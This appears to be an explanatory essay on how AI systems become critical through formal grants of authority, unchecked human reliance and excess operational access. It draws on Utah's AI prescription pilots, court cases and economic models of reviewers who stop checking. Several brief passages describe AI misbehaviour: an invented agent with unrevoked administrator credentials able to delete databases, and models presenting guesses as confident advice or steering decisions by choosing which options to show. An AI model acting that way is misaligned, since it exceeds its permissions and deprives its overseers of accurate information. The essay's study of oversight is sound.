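# Formal authority, de facto dependence and operational access: three ways an AI system becomes critical

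## What makes an AI system critical, and the three ways it happens

An AI system is critical when its failure or misbehaviour would do serious harm before anyone could correct it. Safety engineers have long applied the word to software in weapons and vehicles. It now also fits programs that approve insurance claims, scores that influence a caseworker's decision, and software that maintains other software. A system can become critical in three ways: an organization gives it the right to decide, staff stop checking its output, or it has passwords and permissions that let it act regardless of what anyone intended it to do.

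### How much harm, and how much time

How critical a system is depends on how much harm a failure could do and whether someone could notice and reverse it in time. A system is highly critical only if the harm could be serious and no one is likely to reverse the failure in time. A spelling checker makes frequent mistakes, often unnoticed, but they do little harm. A program that sends a large bank transfer to the wrong account could ruin a customer, but if the bank holds transfers overnight and a clerk compares them with the orders each morning, the mistake takes an hour to fix.

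How critical a system is doesn't depend on how often it fails, and a very reliable system can be very critical. *System Safety* (2012), the US Department of Defense's standard for hazards in military equipment, separates the two because past data give no failure rate for a single software function. For hardware, engineers combine the severity of a possible accident with its probability. For software, they look at how much control the software has instead of the probability.

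That standard grades software hazards on two scales, severity and control. The highest of the four severity grades covers death, permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. Control has five grades. Software in the top grade runs hazardous equipment, and no person or other mechanism can detect a fault and step in before the accident. Software in the second grade has the same kind of control but leaves time for an independent safeguard to act. In the third grade, someone else must complete the software's commands, or its information has independent back-ups. Software in the fourth grade, "Influential", only supplies information for an operator's decisions, and software in the fifth has no bearing on safety. The two grades together give an index from 1 to 5, which determines how much analysis and testing the developers must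 do. When a failure could kill, software in the top grade of control gets a 1, and its developers must analyse requirements, architecture, design and code. Influential software gets a 3 in the same case, and its developers don't have to analyse design and code. The Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) is the current edition.

That lower grade for advisory software makes sense as long as the operator weighs the information and would catch an error. (Displays that call for an immediate response already rank higher, in the second grade.) Once operators simply do what the screen suggests, the lower grade is based on a check they no longer make.

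Civilian rules rest on much the same two questions. When the European Commission considers adding a use of AI to the EU's list of high-risk uses, *Article 7* of the EU AI Act requires it to weigh eleven criteria, including the possible extent of the harm, the system's autonomy and the chance for a human to override it, and how easily someone could correct or reverse the outcome. Damage to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. The provision takes effect for the listed uses on 2 December 2027. In Canada, federal departments that automate an administrative decision must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions on risk and 41 on mitigation. It sorts projects into four impact levels, which depend in part on how long the effects of a decision last and whether the department can undo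 them. Officials who do not know the answer to a question must pick the option with the lowest score, so on the risk questions ignorance makes a system look safer, and organizations tend not to know about unchecked reliance and forgotten permissions.

The word can cause confusion because it has more than one sense. In the security glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, the entry for *criticality* includes both the consequences of a system's incorrect behaviour and the degree to which an organization depends on the system for its work. These seem like separate properties, since one concerns wrong output and the other concerns outages. But an organization that cannot work without a system will hesitate to switch it off when it misbehaves, which prolongs the harm.

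*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists what a timely correction requires. People must be able to see the harmful behaviour, trace it to its source and isolate the parts involved, and they must have the authority to intervene. Correction also depends on how many important functions run through the system and whether an independent fallback could take over. The paper is a conceptual analysis without measurements, but its list shows that an off switch meets few of these conditions by itself. The same question of reversibility applies on a far larger scale to whether AI development as a whole faces a "first critical try", a first attempt at which failure would be beyond repair.

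### AI agents and foundation models

A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model that serves as the base for many products and services. Its developer trains it once on a very broad collection of text or other data, and others then adapt it with instructions, examples or further training. The same model can underlie a customer-service chatbot, a medical note-taker and a tool for writing software. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) pointed out that, as a result, several automated decisions about one person may all come from the same model.

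On its own, a language model only produces text. An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. The surrounding software treats some of the model's output as commands, carries them out and feeds the results back to the model, which produces the next command, and this loop can run for many steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, adds to its definition that agents pursue goals with little or no human oversight and can delegate tasks to other agents.

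Whether an AI system is critical therefore depends on where and how it is used, and the model's general ability is a poor guide. Sienicki and Sienicki note that identical models can carry quite different risks if one runs in an isolated test while the other has tools and a role in consequential decisions. They add that a text-only system can still have considerable influence if people act on what it writes.

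### Three routes and a test for each

Formal authority is a right, granted by a law, a contract or an organization's own rules, to make a decision. The test for it is who may decide. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes this right from real authority, which is effective control over a decision, whoever holds the right to make it. The paper counts custom as a source of formal authority, along with contracts, corporate charters and law. For AI systems, custom is better left out, because a habit of letting the software decide isn't set down in a text that anyone can look up. Such habits belong under the next heading.

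De facto dependence is practical reliance on AI output that people no longer check or could no longer replace. The test is who checks the output, and a job title is not enough of an answer. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, reviewers need adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse, and routine approval without scrutiny protects little. "Human in the loop", the usual term for a process in which people review and approve each action, describes only the formal arrangement. Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without enough scrutiny, can make the review meaningless even when people still sign off on every action.

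The second half of the definition, about replacement, covers a different situation, in which staff may check the output carefully, find it wrong and still have to use it because the people who knew how to do the work by hand have left. The organization still has legal authority over the system and physical access to the machines, but it has lost much of its practical freedom to intervene. The EU AI Act also refers to dependence, but to that of the person affected by an outcome who cannot opt out of it. That kind of dependence affects how much harm a failure does, but it doesn't show whether anyone inside the organization is checking the output.

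Operational access is the technical ability to act, which a system gets from credentials (such as passwords and keys), permissions and connections to other systems. The test is what the system can do without a person completing the step. This has little to do with what the system is supposed to do. *CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI agents in companies, requires keeping the user's access separate from the agent's. Suppose an employee who is authorized to pay suppliers asks an agent to sort some invoices. The employee has not given the agent the right to pay anyone, but if the agent works under the employee's login, it can still pay the suppliers.

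A list of the agent's own permissions can also understate its reach. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes two ways this happens. An agent that cannot read sensitive data may still be able to approve someone else's request to read it. An agent may also be able to influence other agents, whose actions then extend what it can do. Each permission looks harmless to a reviewer who checks them one at a time.

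### Three invented cases

The routes would hardly need separate names if they always went together. Three invented cases show how they come apart.

An insurer's claims policy, adopted by its board, lets a program approve claims of up to 200 euros. Two auditors re-examine one payment in ten, find a few errors every week and recover the money. The program can only queue small payments. A mistake repeated across thousands of claims would add up, but the auditors would probably catch it within days. The program's criticality is therefore low, although it is the only one of the three systems with any formal authority to decide.

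A benefits office buys software that gives each recipient a fraud score from 0 to 100. Under the office's rules, a caseworker decides whether to stop someone's payments. In practice, caseworkers read the score without opening the file, and for three years they have stopped the payments of everyone who scored above 80. The software only displays the score and cannot stop a payment itself. Suppose an update raises the scores of people with two employers. Hundreds of them lose their income, and the office learns of it months later, from appeals. On the military scale above, this software would count as merely influential.

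A company uses an AI agent to watch its servers at night and propose repairs. An engineer must approve every change and reads every proposal carefully. But the person who installed the agent gave its account administrator credentials, because that was the quickest way to get it working, and nobody revoked them. The agent is therefore able to do nearly anything on those servers without the engineer, including deleting the customer database and its backups in under a minute. The approval rule holds only while the agent follows the procedure, because no technical barrier enforces it. A misread instruction would be enough to cause the deletion.

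The same foundation model could power all three.

### How each route grows, and who can see it

The routes also leave different traces, which matters to anyone who has to find out which of them an organization has gone down.

| Route | Test | How it grows | Evidence it leaves | Who can normally see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal authority | Who may decide? | Dated grants: a contract, a policy, a new law | Documents | Lawyers, compliance staff, senior managers; sometimes the public |
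| De facto dependence | Who checks? | Gradual drift, with no date | Behaviour: how closely reviewers look, what they change, whether they could work without the system | Reviewers and their supervisors, if anyone looks |
| Operational access | What can it do unaided? | Accumulated permissions, each one small | System records: accounts, permission settings, activity logs | System administrators and security staff; sometimes the supplier |

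Formal authority is the easiest to trace because somebody had to grant it. Canada's questionnaire includes a question about whether a project needs new legal or policy authority, and departments must publish the results and review them whenever the system's functions or scope change. An outsider can reconstruct much of the history from such documents, though they may be out of date or badly drafted.

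Drift produces no such paperwork. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that how closely people monitor an AI agent changes with how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, and practical matters such as time and fatigue. Monitoring can change for any of these reasons without a decision that someone would write down. The study relies on self-reports from one profession and does not show that attention falls steadily over the years. But it does show that attention changes while the rules stay the same, which is enough for drift to occur.

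Permissions accumulate in another way. Each one is recorded and usually has a sensible reason, such as a new task, an urgent repair or a connection to one more database. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that operators may widen a system's role after deployment, so the restrictions in place on the first day are weak evidence of later limits. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a 2026 paper on how to hand tasks to agents, proposes that access rights should by default last only as long as the agent keeps meeting set measures of trust, with continuous checks and automatic withdrawal. Without some such mechanism, a permission remains after the reason for it has gone, as happened with the agent on the night shift.

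Organizations tend to get into trouble over the last column of the table. A lawyer who reads the maintenance agent's contract will correctly find that the agent has no right to decide anything. The administrator who could list the agent's permissions may never have seen the contract. In the benefits office, both could do their work perfectly and still miss the problem, because it is in what caseworkers do between opening a score and signing a form.

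Each of the three ways a system becomes critical needs a different safeguard. Requiring a human to make the final decision would change nothing at the benefits office, where a human already does. Removing any credentials the fraud software holds would not help either, because it never needed them. If a second engineer reviewed the maintenance agent's proposals, the agent would still have its administrator password.

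## Listing the decisions an AI system has been formally given

The search for formal authority begins with documents. A statute may allow a public body to decide by computer. A regulatory waiver exempts one company or product from a rule that reserves a decision for a licensed professional. An organization's delegation schedule sets out who may approve what and up to which amount, and it can list software as an approver. Board resolutions record larger or unusual grants of authority. A supplier and a customer can also agree by contract that a program's output will bind them both.

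A search for the word "AI" will miss many of these texts, because older ones use terms like "computer program" or "automatic means". A better method is to list every kind of decision that moves money or changes a person's rights, treatment or job, and then find the document that names the decision-maker. Sometimes the document names an official but a program makes the decision in practice, in which case the problem to investigate is unchecked reliance.

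Each grant then gets an entry with five details: what the system may decide, the limit in money or scope, who may overrule it, how the grant ends, and who is liable for a mistake. In the earlier insurer example, the program may approve claims of up to 200 euros, the auditors may reverse a payment, the board may withdraw the policy, and the insurer bears the loss. The policy has no end date, and probably nobody noticed this until someone tried to fill in the entry.

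### Utah's prescription agreement

In January 2026, Utah announced the first state-approved program in the US in which an AI system legally participates in renewing prescriptions (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). The system belongs to Doctronic, a health technology company. A patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle or its label, and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent tests. The system then recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

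The grant itself is in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 in spite of its title. The office can set a state rule aside for a limited time to test a product, if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. An entry for the agreement as signed would look like this:

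| Detail | Entry |
|---|---|
| Subject | Renewing a Utah resident's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days |
| Limits | 192 listed drugs; no controlled substances, new prescriptions or changes of treatment; a limited number of renewals before the patient must see a clinician |
| Review by doctors | Before issue for the first 250 patients; after issue for the next 1,000; then a monthly check of 5–10% of renewals |
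| Who may overrule | The reviewing doctor; pharmacists and patients can also send a case to a doctor |
| How it ends | After 12 months, with one possible extension; the office or the company may end it at any time, for any reason |
| Who is liable | Doctronic; injured patients keep their legal remedies |

Strictly speaking, the agreement gives rights to Doctronic and none to its AI. Doctronic may use the AI to authorize renewals, and the state's licensing division promises not to enforce certain rules against the company as long as it keeps to the terms.

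The drug list runs from vitamin D to antidepressants and blood thinners, so the harm from a wrong renewal varies widely within a single grant. The state has since removed butalbital (for headaches) and flecainide (for irregular heartbeat), according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The list now has 190 entries.

Accounts of the 250 reviews conflict because the rule changed. The signed agreement requires doctors to check renewals in advance for the first 250 patients in total, whatever drugs they take, so reviews for 250 patients on blood-pressure tablets could have ended advance review for blood thinners too. The office later amended this, according to its FAQ. Each group of medications now leaves advance review separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. The new rule is much stricter, because if the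 groups are the nine drug classes on the original list, doctors will check 2,250 renewals before the whole list is free of advance review.

In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a doctor, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the rest. They thought 31% of the referrals were overcautious. After a second doctor reviewed the disputed renewals, at least one doctor had found 97% of the recommended renewals appropriate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

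These figures are only partly reassuring. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has begun an independent review. They also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a symptom it had failed to ask about. The 97% counts a renewal as sound if either doctor approved it, so it could not have been lower than the 91%. State officials gave a fair reply to the 91% in *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical licensing board, where they noted that clinicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other.

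It is hard to say whether 91% is enough to move on, because the signed agreement lists the agreement rate as a benchmark but sets no pass mark. Utah's later agreement with Legion Health, for psychiatric medication, does set one. Doctors must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's 91% and the more generous 97% both fall below these thresholds.

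Safety reports so far cover a system under full review. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's progress page for the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state had heard of no serious incidents about three months after the launch. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a malicious user might exploit, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

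In July, doctors in the trial were still reviewing every renewal, and the company expected to move to full automation soon (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Fierce Healthcare also found the pilot in its first phase after seven months. The agreement does eventually allow AI to approve some renewals "without a physician signing off", which is how Medical Economics (2026) described the trial in January. The original 12 months ended in late October 2026. The office had said it would have to decide whether to continue, so the grant has lapsed unless the office extended it, and listing it as current requires seeing the extension.

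#### Who can stop it, and who pays

The state's medical licensing board learned of the agreement only after the launch. In April, 11 of its 14 members asked for an immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that each refill requires a fresh clinical judgement, and that patients who skip it may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Officials refused, saying that a doctor was still reviewing every decision, and reminded the board that its role is advisory (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The board therefore does not belong under "who may overrule", although a patient might well assume that it does. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board.

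Liability is less clear than the table suggests. A licensed doctor's name appears on every prescription, and the company must carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or insure itself. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy assures patients that the licensing standards for the responsible clinicians are "untouched". But in the signed agreement, the licensing division, which would normally discipline a doctor for careless renewals, agrees not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against a doctor who is merely the named prescriber, relies on the AI and has no direct contact with the patient. An injured patient could still sue. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, found the contract unclear on accountability, TechTarget reported. Mello explained in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that the courts have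 not settled the matter either, mostly because nobody has yet brought them a case.

Mello also warned of scope creep, in which approval of one narrow use quickly leads to much wider use. In April, Utah officials defended the Doctronic pilot partly by saying that the AI could not start a new prescription. By September, another company, Nolla Health, had launched a pilot in which AI starts prescriptions for acne treatments applied to the skin. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes its stages: doctors approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, the system issues them alone for the next 500 with a daily check afterwards, and doctors then check a weekly sample. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027. Each of these steps has its own published agreement, so the expansion is easy to follow, though it may not be wise. However, a state can waive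 only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that federal law might still treat the Nolla system as a medical device that needs the Food and Drug Administration's permission.

### When a computer's output counts as a decision

Utah's grants are temporary exceptions to ordinary law. Some countries provide for automated decisions in their ordinary law, and they differ on who counts as the decision-maker.

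Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows an authority to issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means if another legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgement in the case. Tax law permits it for assessments that give no reason for an official to look at the individual case. Since Section 35a grants no permission by itself, an inventory must cite the specific provision that does. An authority that may choose whether to grant an exemption has discretion, so an official has to make that decision. Excluding discretion and judgement also rules out many of the uses for which an agency would want AI, since decisions that leave no room for judgement can usually be made with fixed rules.

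Australia went further in section 495A of its Migration Act. The immigration minister may arrange for computer programs, under the minister's control, to make any decision that the minister may or must make under the designated migration laws. Unlike the German law, the section does not exclude discretionary decisions. The law treats the program's decision as the minister's own, so an applicant has a decision to challenge and the minister must answer for it, even if the minister has never heard of the case. Section 495B lets the minister replace some computer-based decisions with more favourable ones.

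*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows what can happen without such a provision. Mr Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office tax and interest. In 2014 he received a letter in a deputy commissioner's name, which gave about A$839,000, interest included, as the amount that would clear his debt if he paid by a certain date. After he paid, the office demanded more interest. It explained that the letter was a mistake and that an officer had entered details into a template system without checking the letter it produced. The Full Federal Court ruled, two to one, that the office had never decided to cancel the interest. The majority held that a decision requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion as well as an outward expression of it, and that no official had reached that conclusion. Justice Kerr, dissenting, thought that the legal idea of a decision had to keep up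 with how agencies now work, and that people should be able to rely on a letter like this one.

The majority's test would cause trouble for any system that works without an official's involvement. If the output is not a decision, the person who relied on it may be unable to enforce it, and a person it harmed may have nothing to appeal against. Organizations can avoid much of this with one sentence in the grant that says whose decision the output counts as. (Data protection law may restrict solely automated decisions whatever the grant says.)

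### Companies, agents in government and a "minister"

Business law has so far kept people in the top positions. Delaware, where a large share of big American companies are registered, has long required every corporate director to be a natural person. A board can let software approve payments or set prices, but it can't make software a director. In 2025 the state adopted a resolution asking its AI commission to design a testing scheme for AI agents. Proposals in Delaware and Argentina for companies run by AI would go further by letting software manage the business instead of carrying out tasks for its managers. Because a proposal gives no system the right to decide anything, a company with interests in either place should list it as pending, with the date someone last checked, and change the entry only when a law takes effect. Who pays when an AI-run company causes harm and has no money needs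 to be settled before then, because in Utah, Germany and Australia there is always a company, authority or minister behind the software.

In 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that a national AI system would join its cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026. An advisory member has no vote, so this gives the system influence at most. In April 2026 the government added a plan to run half of its sectors, services and operations with AI agents within two years. The plan sets a target for how much work agents should do, but doesn't specify which decisions they may take, up to what limit, or who can veto them. Each ministry will have to settle that for each service. The two-year deadline creates an obvious risk that agents will start work before anyone has written the rules for them.

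Albania's Diella has a grander title than any of these systems, but the title supplies none of the five details. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, until then a virtual assistant on the government's online services portal, as the minister for public procurement and said it would make state tenders free of corruption. However, the president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and operating the virtual minister, so Rama holds the office and Diella is a tool for which he answers. Whether Diella has formal authority depends on whether a rule makes its choice of winner binding on the body that awards the contract. Rama said tender decisions would pass to Diella step by step, which is a plan for such rules.

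### Safeguards for formal authority

Formal authority is the easiest of the three routes to limit, because whoever writes the grant can write the limits into it. The usual limits are stages, caps, an expiry date, a named person who can revoke the grant, and a right of appeal.

An AI system can be given independence in stages, but the evidence from each stage holds only for the cases and software that people tested. Utah dealt with differences between cases when it began to count each group of drugs separately. Changes to the software are a harder problem. Adam Oskowitz, a founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals now that doctors have found it overcautious. Fewer needless referrals would help patients, but the tuned system would differ somewhat from the one whose renewals the doctors checked. The agreement as signed does not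 require a changed system to return to the first phase. A grant of authority should specify the version it covers and the changes that require a new test.

Caps need to cover the total as well as each decision. The insurer's program could wrongly approve 10,000 claims of 150 euros each, paying out 1.5 million euros without exceeding its limit on any single claim. A daily cap on the total would stop it much sooner. Nolla's early stages cap the number of patients at 100 and then 500, but Doctronic's final phase has no such cap.

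An expiry date ends the authority even if nobody acts, which is its main advantage over a review date that people can miss. However, it ends only the legal right. If Doctronic's connection to the pharmacies stays open after the term, the system can keep sending renewals it no longer has authority to send, so someone has to be responsible for closing the connection on the expiry date.

Whoever can revoke an AI system's authority needs good information to use that power well. Utah's office can cancel the Doctronic agreement at any time, but at first it learned about the pilot mainly from the company's monthly reports, which is why the independent review matters. A company should name a person and a deputy who can suspend the system without waiting for a meeting.

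Appeals work well against wrongful refusals but badly against wrongful approvals. A patient whose prescription renewal the AI refuses will probably ask for a doctor, but one who receives the tablets they asked for has no reason to complain, even if the drug has stopped being safe for them. Only a check of approved cases, such as the monthly sample in Utah, is likely to find that mistake.

None of these limits can work on an unwritten grant of authority. In the benefits office described earlier, caseworkers defer to the fraud score out of habit. That habit has no expiry date, no cap and no document to revoke. An appeal would be against the caseworker's decision, and the people hearing it might never look at the score.

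An AI system can bind an organization without having been given formal authority to do so. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's website chatbot had told a customer that he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling, which was contrary to the airline's policy. Nobody had given the chatbot the right to change refund terms, but a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay compensation because it was responsible for what its website told customers. Mr Pintarich also relied on a computer's mistake and lost, though his legal claim was different. An organization can't count on a court to disregard what its software has told people.

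Even a well-written grant of authority can become outdated when staff send the system new kinds of cases because it handled the old ones well. Comparing a month of the system's decisions with its entry in the list can show whether this has happened. A claim for 900 euros among the insurer's automatic approvals would mean that someone had raised the limit without asking the board.

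## Why people who keep the final say stop checking

The caseworkers in the benefits office still have the legal right to decide, but they have stopped reading the files, though nobody told them to. Long before AI, economists studying bosses and subordinates found a reason for this kind of behaviour that doesn't depend on anyone being lazy.

Simon (1951), in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, compared employment with an ordinary sale and asked what limits people would rationally place on an employer's authority. Simon says a boss has authority when a worker lets the boss's decision determine what the worker does. Workers normally allow this only within a certain range of instructions, their "area of acceptance". For example, a secretary will type any letter the boss dictates but won't move to another city on request.

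For Simon, authority depends on whether people will obey. Aghion and Tirole took up that definition but added that everyone may be willing to obey a boss who knows too little to give a useful order. Such a boss has formal authority, but whoever has the information has the real authority.

### A boss who knows less than the subordinate

In their model, a boss and a subordinate can carry out at most one of three or more projects, which all look alike until someone investigates. The boss's best project would bring her a gain of B. The subordinate has his own favourite, which may be easier for him or better for his career. If his favourite goes ahead, the boss gets only αB on average. The number α, which is above 0 and at most 1, measures how well their interests agree. At least one project is so bad that picking blindly would be worse than doing nothing.

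The boss learns what every project is worth with probability E. Her investigation costs her g(E) in time and effort, and the cost climbs more and more steeply as she gets closer to certainty. The subordinate learns the same facts with probability e. Her expected payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

The first term covers the cases in which she learns about the projects herself and picks the one she prefers. The second covers those in which only the subordinate has learned anything and she accepts his proposal. The third is the cost of her investigation. If neither learns anything, no project goes ahead and she gains nothing.

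A boss who has learned nothing about the projects should expect a loss if she picks one blindly and gets zero if she refuses to act. If she accepts her subordinate's proposal, she gets αB on average, which is more than zero. She could still overrule him, but she has no better idea, so she does best to approve his proposal without examining it.

She decides how hard to investigate in the same way. Learning the facts brings her B, but waiting for a proposal and accepting it would bring her αeB on average. Checking therefore gains her only (1 − αe)B, and she keeps checking until the burden of the last bit of checking, g′(E), equals that gain, so (1 − αe)B = g′(E). The better informed the subordinate is, and the closer his interests are to hers, the less she checks.

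The superior loses all control only because the subordinate's preferred project never leaves her worse off than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole point out that if some projects would harm her, she can refuse to sign until he gives her verifiable evidence that rules those projects out. A claims clerk who can't judge whether a repair bill is reasonable can still insist on proof that the policy was in force.

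### An AI in the subordinate's place

Now suppose the subordinate is an AI system. Its capability determines e, and α has to account for its mistakes as well as any difference in aims. For example, let B = 1, α = 0.9 and g(E) = E²/2. This formula for the burden of checking is a simplification, because Aghion and Tirole assume that g rises infinitely steeply as E approaches complete certainty, and here it doesn't. But it gives a simple rule for checking, E = 1 − αe.

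| AI's capability (e) | Reviewer finds out and decides (E) | AI in effect decides, (1 − E)e | Neither knows, so nothing happens | Reviewer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.550 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.190 | 0.729 | 0.081 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 0.109 | 0.882 | 0.009 | 0.90 |

As the AI improves over two upgrades, checking falls from 55% of cases to 19% and then to about 11%. The share of cases that the AI in effect decides rises from about 23% to 73% and then to 88%. The organization's rules, including who has the final say, do not change.

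In this version, the reviewer investigates while the AI is still working on the case. Many real tools show her the AI's recommendation first. Aghion and Tirole also describe a boss who investigates only after she receives a proposal. Her decision to check doesn't depend on e, because she already has the proposal to fall back on. With the same numbers, she checks only 10% of proposals, even from the weakest AI in the table.

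The model's assumption that a subordinate who has learned nothing prefers to admit it fits AI badly, because a language model may present a guess as a confident recommendation. If the reviewer can't tell guesses from informed recommendations, approving them all unchecked makes sense only when they are, on average, better than doing nothing.

Even a reviewer who investigates may have less control than the table suggests, because the boss in the model who learns the facts learns them about every project. An AI system often chooses which options to show and how to describe the trade-offs. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to AI that supports management decisions, warns that this alone can give the system real authority while managers keep the sign-off. For example, a manager who carefully compares three suppliers has no say over a fourth that the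 system didn't show.

### Overload, urgency and too many bosses

Overload can be modelled as a doubling of the cost of checking, from E²/2 to E². The reviewer then checks half as often at every level of AI capability. For the AI with e = 0.9, she checks 9.5% of cases instead of 19%, and the AI in effect decides 81% of cases instead of 73%. Her payoff falls only from 0.83 to 0.82, so she has little reason to complain about the workload.

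Reviewers check each case less often when they have more cases to review, just as they do when each check takes more effort. In Aghion and Tirole's treatment of overload, the burden on a boss depends on her total effort across all her subordinates. With the simple formula, a reviewer responsible for ten AI systems like this one would check each in 1.9% of cases. Better accuracy may not make up for the extra volume. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that receives three times as many applications because AI has made them easier to produce. Even if better screening halves its error rate, the agency will approve 50% more harmful applications than before.

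Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm should overload its managers somewhat, because a subordinate who knows that his boss is too busy to overrule him has more reason to develop good proposals. An AI whose capability is fixed does not study a case harder when its reviewer is busy, so an overloaded reviewer loses control without getting better proposals.

Urgency applies to AI with no such change. If every day of investigation delays a product that will soon be obsolete, the boss takes only a quick look, and if she trusts the subordinate enough, she doesn't look at all. A bank employee who has to rule on a suspicious card payment while the customer waits at the till faces the same pressure. Checking afterwards relieves that pressure, but by then a wrong decision may not be worth reversing. In Aghion and Tirole's example, a boss who reviews projects after they have started lets the small ones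 continue even when she knows they were mistakes, because stopping them would cost more than she would recover.

Having several bosses can also reduce checking. Suppose two reviewers share the gain from a correct decision equally, and each knows that the other may catch a mistake. With e = 0.9 and the original formula for the burden of checking, each learns the facts in just under 9% of cases. The chance that at least one of them does is about 17%, compared with 19% for a single reviewer. But if the formula makes a little checking easy and thorough checking prohibitively hard, two reviewers catch more mistakes than one does. Bosses with conflicting aims each have a reason to check for themselves. A human subordinate may play them off against each other, but an AI would have to act strategically to do that.

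A boss may also hold back on purpose, to build a reputation for intervening only in important matters. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping because she knows enough to overrule her subordinate but chooses not to, again to encourage his initiative. This hardly applies to AI, for the same reason as before. A bonus for good results makes the subordinate work harder and can bring his interests closer to the boss's, so she monitors him less. Training an AI on the organization's own measure of success should similarly lead its reviewer to check it less.

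### Keeping people motivated when the AI could decide

So far the human has had the final say. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) asked whether an organization should give it to an AI instead. They adapted Aghion and Tirole's model to an owner who has an AI that shares her aims and an employee who only partly shares them. She gives one of them the right to decide, and the employee then chooses how hard to study the case.

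If the AI has the final say, the employee's work matters only when the AI fails to find an answer, so he does less of it. Athey and colleagues call this falling asleep at the wheel. Suppose the AI finds the owner's best option in 60% of cases. The owner gets 90% of her full gain on average from the employee's favourite, and the employee gets half of his from the AI's choice. With the earlier cost formula and both full gains set at 1, the employee learns the facts in 70% of cases when he has the final say and in 40% when the AI has it. The owner's average gain is 0.81 when the employee has the final say and 0.74 when the AI has it.

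With no AI, though, she would get 0.90. The AI would have to find the best option in about 89% of cases before she did better by putting it in charge than by not having it. These numbers overstate how well the employee does without AI, because the simple formula assumes he learns everything when he has no AI to fall back on, and real employees don't. But they show why Athey and colleagues conclude that an owner may prefer a less reliable AI than she could have. She may even choose a biased one, whose recommendations the employee dislikes enough that he studies the case to avoid them. This holds only if employees' effort responds strongly to the AI's quality and their aims are close enough to the owner's. If a nearly perfect AI is available, she should let it decide.

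Susan Athey told Miller (2020) that it may be worth leaving people in charge even when the AI would decide better, "because that motivates them to pay attention." In the example, having the final say makes the employee pay more attention but doesn't restore it fully. He still learns the facts in only 70% of cases, because he can fall back on the AI's answer if he fails.

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested a similar prediction on 181 professional recruiters. Each judged 44 job applications on mathematical ability, for which test scores gave the right answers. Some had an AI that was right about 85% of the time, others had one that was right about 75% of the time, and they knew which they had. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each application, followed its advice more often and made slightly worse decisions.

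The evidence on time and effort fits the theory well, but the evidence on decisions is weaker. Collins (2024) calculates in *Human-AI collaboration* that recruiters were right about 74% of the time with the better AI, 75% with the worse one and 72% with none. Dell'Acqua found a statistically significant difference between the two AI groups only on a scale that also accounted for the recruiters' confidence, and Collins doubts that this difference would replicate. More damaging to the theory is his point that recruiters who accepted everything the better AI recommended would have been right 85% of the time. The actual recruiters lost about 11 percentage points by overruling it, so they deferred too little on this task.

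### When deference becomes a failure

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a reviewer can benefit from deferring to the AI. Her payoff in the table rises from 0.60 to 0.90 as she checks less. If her employer ordered her to keep checking 55% of cases after the AI had reached 0.99, her payoff would drop to 0.80, because she would spend most of her effort confirming good recommendations. A low rate of checking therefore does not prove negligence. However, a more reliable system does not always need less checking. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated how often people in a flight simulation should look at an automated task, and the best rate was the same however reliable the automation was. The right amount of checking depends on how much effort a check takes and what it can achieve.

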